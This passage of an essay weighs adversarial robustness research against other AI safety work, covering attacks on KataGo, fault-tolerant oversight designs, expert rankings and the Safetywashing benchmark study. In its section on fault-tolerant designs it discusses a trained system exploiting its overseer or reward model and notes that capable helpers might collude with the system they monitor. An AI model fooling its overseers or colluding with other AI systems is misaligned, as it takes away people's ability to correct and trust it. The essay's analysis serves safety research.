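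The FAR.AI essay, some of whose authors worked on this attack, reports that training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A new opponent starting from random play could begin to win decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time. Against a version of KataGo trained to resist the attack, it needed 6%. The defense made the attack take about 20 times as much training, but this was still a small fraction of the training KataGo needed.

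Letting KataGo search longer helped surprisingly little. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, and about 2,000 positions are enough for superhuman play. An early version of the attack won 99% of games when KataGo played without search, but failed once KataGo searched just 32 positions per move. The later "cyclic" attack, which involves stones arranged in a ring, still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million.

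The attack also worked on other Go programs, though far less often. Without any adjustment, it won about 3% of games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. But a Go player on the team adapted the strategy after a few games and then beat Leela Zero frequently.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defenses for KataGo. The researchers aimed only for a program that makes no mistakes a person could easily correct and that an opponent trained with little compute can't reliably beat. One defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. All three defended programs were still vulnerable to cyclic attacks, even though the researchers knew about this type of attack in advance.

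KataGo's superhuman average skill did not make it robust, so capability alone does not guarantee robustness. Greater capability may still help. Larger reward models withstood more optimization in experiments by Gao and colleagues, and larger filters caught more jailbreaks in Anthropic's tests. For language models, Hendrycks and Woodside overstate the case when they write that general progress barely helps adversarial robustness. Go programs are also built only for Go, and a more general system might recognize a strange position as a trap.

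Helper systems need to become robust faster than the main system gets better at finding their errors. Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited a reward model no more than a language model with 1.2 billion did, which is mildly encouraging. But they compared only two sizes, and neither model was capable of a deliberate attack.

### Designs that tolerate fallible models

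If developers can't make helpers robust, they could try to design training so that a fooled helper does less damage. FAR.AI's essay calls this fault-tolerant alignment and recommends it over more work on robustness. It compares the approach to computer security, where engineers routinely assume that some programs have flaws and give each one only the access it needs.

One such design isolates the helper. If a tool only checks the finished system, the system should not be able to query it, and developers should not train on its results. This removes both the feedback needed to develop an attack and the incentive to do so. Isolation can't protect a reward model, because its purpose is to provide feedback.

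Developers could also use several helpers that work in different ways, such as one that tests the system's behavior and another that inspects its internal workings. If a dangerous system has a 20% chance of fooling each of three helpers, and those chances are independent, it has a 0.8% chance of fooling all three. But adversarial examples often work on more than one model, and if the same trick fools every helper, the chance could be as high as 20%. Capable helpers might also cooperate with the system they are supposed to watch. Hendrycks and Woodside list this as an objection to robustness work.

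A third approach limits how hard the main system optimizes. Developers can start with a model that imitates people, improve it a little with a reward model, and stop before the true score begins to fall. They can't see the true score, so they have to guess where to stop. They also give up some performance, which a company in a competitive market may not want to do.

The essay's most original proposal is to rewind training when people discover that the main system has exploited the overseer. They would correct the overseer, return the main system to an earlier version and continue from there. The overseer then wouldn't have to withstand every new trick, as long as the same one didn't fool it repeatedly. Comparing the system trained before the correction with the one trained after it might also reveal exploits that people had missed. Rewinding would take extra computation, and people would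 still have to discover enough of the errors for the corrections to be useful. FAR.AI presents all these designs as research directions, not tested methods.

They are attempts to follow Carlini's advice that alignment researchers avoid problems that contain adversarial examples as a special case. He says in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that there are many ways to do this but does not name any.

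The three routes differ in how much they depend on models that resist adversarial examples, which Carlini warns against relying on. A reward model that no amount of optimization could fool would have to resist them, and so would a classifier that must never miss an injury. FAR.AI expects that a solution to either problem would carry over to many other robustness problems, and considers this a reason to expect both to be extremely hard. Greenblatt's plan avoids this dependence because its monitors need to work only some of the time.

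Fault-tolerant designs only partly remove the need for robustness. FAR.AI concedes in its essay that even a well-isolated system needs some core component that people can trust. That component should be easier to secure than a whole AI system, because it can be small and do a narrow job. But if its job is to judge work that people can't judge themselves, a small component may not be capable enough.

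## How has robustness been ranked against other safety research?

Three attempts to score AI safety topics between 2020 and 2025 all ranked robustness well below the top, though for different reasons. In one, robustness got full marks for importance but few for neglectedness, because many people already worked on it. In the other two, the scorers were less convinced that it would prevent a disaster.

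### Important but crowded

In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside gave each topic one to three points for importance, neglectedness and tractability. In the formula for marginal value these three factors multiply, so the last column multiplies the points:

| Topic | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (models assert only what they hold to be true) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
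| Power-averseness (models avoid gaining more power than they need) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Anomaly detection (flagging unusual inputs or behavior) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Trojans (hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Interpretable uncertainty (models report how sure they are) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
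| Transparency (understanding what happens inside a model) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Hendrycks and Woodside gave adversarial robustness three points for importance because they think superintelligence can't be safe unless it is highly reliable. They gave it two for tractability because projects were ready to start and the research was progressing, if slowly.

The score of one point for neglectedness has two exceptions. Few academics studied the robustness of large systems, because they lacked the computing power. Researchers had also done little on long-term threat models, in which the defender may not know the type of attack in advance and the attacker may have a very large budget.

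The products are only a rough guide, since a three-point scale hides large differences. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that "a handful of people" worked on power-averseness, while the literature on adversarial examples already had thousands of papers. The real ratio was probably in the hundreds, but the neglectedness scores differ only by a factor of three. Anomaly detection scored one point higher than robustness on neglectedness, but its literature was also much smaller. Its most cited paper had somewhat more than 1,000 citations, while one robustness paper had more than 10,000.

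### Critch's scores for a neighboring topic

In 2020, Andrew Critch, a researcher concerned with existential risk from AI, scored ten research topics by how much they would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He did not score adversarial robustness, and the closest topic on his list was out-of-distribution robustness, which deals with how systems perform in conditions unlike those in their training. The two problems overlap only partly, because such conditions can arise without anyone choosing them to make the system fail.

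He gave out-of-distribution robustness 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, the lowest score on the list, tied with preference learning (teaching an AI system what people want). Interpretability and accountability each got 8. He rated the neglect of out-of-distribution robustness at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and expected it to fall to 1 by 2030. He gave it a higher score for educational value, 4 out of 10, because he thinks people worried about extinction can learn something from the work. He calls all the scores "entirely subjective" and says he deferred to nobody else's judgment.

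One of his reasons is that people in this area rarely think hard about society, so they tend not to foresee what their technology will do. The other is that companies will mostly use the results to release more AI products sooner. They need products that work in changing conditions, so they will pay for this research anyway.

The second reason depends on how companies decide when to release a system. Critch assumes they wait until it is reliable enough. Better research then brings the release forward without making the released system more reliable. A commenter on his post suggested that companies instead trade reliability off against other qualities, such as speed. As an illustration, suppose a system scores 80 on each, both scores rise by one point a month, and research adds 10 points to reliability at once:

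| The company releases the system when | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 90 | After 10 months, with reliability 90 | Immediately, with reliability 90 |
| Reliability and speed add up to 180 | After 10 months, with reliability 90 | After 5 months, with reliability 95 |

Under the second rule, half of the improvement reaches the users. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he treats it as roughly the only factor. His view is hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's tests, in which the best-protected models were probably over 200 times as expensive to jailbreak as the weakest one. Companies evidently have no shared minimum standard for this kind of reliability, although each could have its own.

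Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed with how Critch ranked out-of-distribution robustness and preference learning relative to governance problems. Shah estimated a 10% chance that AI systems would end up trying to do something nobody wants, with existentially bad results, if nobody worked on the problem for the sake of the long-term future. His estimate was that low mainly because companies already have strong incentives to prevent this outcome, so he and Critch may well agree about the incentives. Shah thought they might disagree about governance, where he was much more optimistic that society's default solutions would be good enough.

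Critch's argument about incentives does not apply well to adversarial robustness. Every customer benefits from a product that copes with new conditions, but making a product resistant to attack often makes it worse for customers who are never attacked, which is one reason companies rarely use robust image classifiers. Companies have commercial reasons to stop jailbreaks, but the large differences in how well models resist them suggest that those reasons motivate some companies much more than others.

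His neglect scores don't carry over either, because he measures neglect by how much technical progress a topic still needs, regardless of how many people are working on it. By that definition, adversarial robustness could count as badly neglected even after 16,500 papers. This is a sensible way to describe an unsolved problem, but a funder also needs to know whether another paper will help.

### A survey of 53 experts

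The broadest ranking comes from a survey led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Each expert chose the broad categories he or she knew and rated the areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

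- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. Neglectedness has no separate rating, but the second statement partly covers it, since $10 million goes further in a small field. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement.

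| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 36 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 |
| Adversarial training for more robust alignment | 42 | 3.80 | 3.60 | 13.68 |
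| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 |
| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 |
| Protection against attacks that query a model to copy or degrade it | 73 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 8.00 |

"Adversarial robustness to perturbations" is the closest match to the research boom, since its description mentions adversarial training and certified defenses. Only four people rated it, so its exact rank means very little. If one of them had answered one point higher on both statements, it would have ranked 56th. Two points higher on both would have put it 44th, and two points lower would have put it 73rd.

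Comparing areas within the survey's robustness category gives somewhat better evidence. All five areas had exactly four ratings on each statement, so the same four people probably rated them all. Differences in how strictly people grade would then mostly cancel out. The raters put control mechanisms first, followed by uncertainty estimates and defenses against poisoning and backdoors (tied), then jailbreaks, and perturbations last. Control mechanisms are ways to use an untrusted model safely, for example by having another system monitor its outputs. So people who chose robustness as an area they knew preferred working around an unreliable model to making it resist small changes.

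Experts may favor their own line of research, and O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this because the survey was anonymous. If the four experts worked on perturbations themselves, their low scores count more against the topic than the same scores from outsiders would. But they could equally have been backdoor or control researchers rating a rival topic.

The survey had a separate entry for adversarial robustness in vision and perception systems, which covers image classifiers. Too few people rated it for a rank, largely because the survey concentrated on language models and most respondents chose other categories. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that their two-year, $10 million limit disadvantages slow or expensive research. A new theory of robustness that took ten years to develop would score badly even if it eventually solved the problem.

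All but one of the experts rated at least one area 4 or higher on both statements, so they were not pessimistic in general. But six of the top ten areas were about evaluating dangerous capabilities. That preference fits the survey's wording, because researchers can show measurable progress within two years much more easily with a new test than with a new defense.

No later survey seems to rank robustness against other technical topics. Before a 2026 summit on existential risk, the organizers asked attendees which of 14 fields most needed significantly more resources, allowing each to choose up to three. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of 58 respondents, well behind advocacy and policy. The survey listed it as a single option, so the results don't show how respondents viewed robustness in particular. The attendees were also a selected group with similar concerns. *The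 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) arranges research priorities by policy area. According to O'Brien and colleagues, its 2025 predecessor did not explicitly rank them.

### Does robustness come free with better AI?

Hendrycks and Woodside believe that general progress in AI barely makes models harder to attack. If they are right, robustness research is more valuable than a count of existing papers suggests, because it does more than slightly speed up improvements that would have happened anyway.

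In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to test such claims. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and combined each model's scores into one capability score. They weighted the benchmarks so that this score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%.

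Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by a safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe. They treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%.

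| Benchmark | What researchers use it for | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Experiments on overseeing AI systems | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Matching human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination | 33.2% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Knowing when an answer is uncertain | 20.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

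A company can improve its results on the first three by training a bigger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

Ren and colleagues found that models' capability correlated highly with their robustness to static attacks, which use the same fixed set of difficult inputs for every model, but relatively little with their robustness to dynamic attacks, which adapt to the model under test. The weak correlation for dynamic attacks fits the AI Security Institute's finding that more capable language models were not much harder to attack. Robustness to dynamic attacks is what matters against a real adversary, and both AutoAttack and human jailbreakers adapt their attacks in this way.

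So the argument passes the test, as long as researchers measure robustness with attacks designed for each model. Hendrycks co-authored *Safetywashing*, so it is not an independent check of his view, but others can repeat the calculation.

But a low correlation does not show that more research would help. The correlation could be low because robustness depends on how much effort each developer puts into it, or because nothing works and the scores are mostly noise. Ren and colleagues similarly say that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A low correlation also does not show that the work would go undone, because safety teams at AI companies have their own reasons to build defenses against jailbreaks.

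Adversarial training makes image models less accurate on unaltered images. Hendrycks and Woodside count this in favor of image robustness research, since such work is unlikely to speed up the development of more powerful AI. They also list it among the criticisms of the field. Developers are reluctant to adopt a method that makes their product worse, so the ideal safety method would leave capability unchanged.

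### Alex Ray's case against adversarial training

Alex Ray, a machine learning researcher, recalls whole rooms of conference posters on small-budget attacks and defenses, nearly all of which claimed to help with AI safety, alignment or robustness. He thinks almost all of those claims were wrong.

He also objects to adversarial training as a way to align advanced AI. When a research team trains against the mistakes it notices until they disappear, this mainly makes the model more useful. The mistakes the team can't see remain. If these include the dangerous ones, the model looks safer but poses the same risk.

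Ray's description conflicts less than it seems to with Hendrycks and Woodside's claim that adversarial training hurts capability. Their claim is about image classifiers, and they concede that training on attacks written by people does seem to improve language models in general. Ray's description fits language models better. Redwood Research's experiment with injuries in stories also supports his worry about unseen mistakes, since the researchers could still construct crude failures after the training.

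Ray's most speculative objection is that adversarial training may remove some weaknesses while adding others of a different kind, just as ordinary training may fix normal errors while introducing adversarial ones. He calls this a "wild conjecture". It has some support from image models, where training against elastic distortions sometimes made models more vulnerable to other attacks, but nobody seems to have measured whether the total number of weaknesses goes up or down. Ray says he would change his mind if the evidence showed a net reduction, and he accepts that training against a strong enough attacker and a wide enough range of attacks might eventually produce a model that nobody could exploit.

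He concludes that adversarial training is a useful machine learning tool but not a good path to aligned AI. He argues only against this method, not against other work that Hendrycks and Woodside would count as robustness, such as detecting attacks or studying attackers with large budgets.

### What would another thousand papers add?

An invented example shows how much the size of a field could matter. Suppose that a field's value is the natural logarithm of its number of papers, so that every doubling adds the same amount. If a field already has N papers, another 1,000 add

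$$\ln\frac{N+1000}{N}$$

If returns are logarithmic, adding 1,000 papers to the 16,500 on adversarial examples yields ln(17,500/16,500), or about 0.06 units. Adding 1,000 papers to a field of 100 yields ln(1,100/100), or about 2.4 units. The same effort therefore adds about 41 times as much in the smaller field if the two fields are equally important and tractable.

The total of 16,500 papers is a high estimate. If we count only the 1,652 that might be about defenses, the next 1,000 add 0.47 units, which is about eight times the first estimate but still only a fifth of what 1,000 papers would add to the small field.

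The result also changes if the new papers address a threat model that nobody has studied. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the example assumes that 100 papers on neighboring topics already help with it and treats it as a separate field of that size. If solving this threat model is as valuable as solving the familiar one, the 1,000 new papers add 2.4 units, even though they appear at the same conferences as the other 16,500.

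| Where the 1,000 papers go | Value added |
|---|---|
| All to familiar threat models | 0.06 |
| 250 to the new threat model, 750 to familiar ones | 1.30 |
| All to the new threat model | 2.40 |

Moving a quarter of the papers yields more than half of the possible benefit, because the first papers on a topic are worth the most. A funder therefore wouldn't need to redirect the whole field.

The benefit also depends on how much solving the new threat model is worth and how easy it is to make progress. If solving it were worth a tenth as much as solving the familiar one, the 1,000 papers would add 0.24 units, still four times what they would add if they were on familiar attacks. If progress were also a fifth as easy, they would add 0.05 units, slightly less than another 1,000 papers on familiar attacks.

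The logarithm is only an assumption, and it works badly for a problem that one discovery could solve. The calculation also leaves out anything the older papers contribute to the new topic beyond the 100 already counted. The existing rules for testing defenses would make it easier to study a new kind of attacker, but the defenses themselves probably couldn't be reused, since robustness to one attack often fails to carry over to another.
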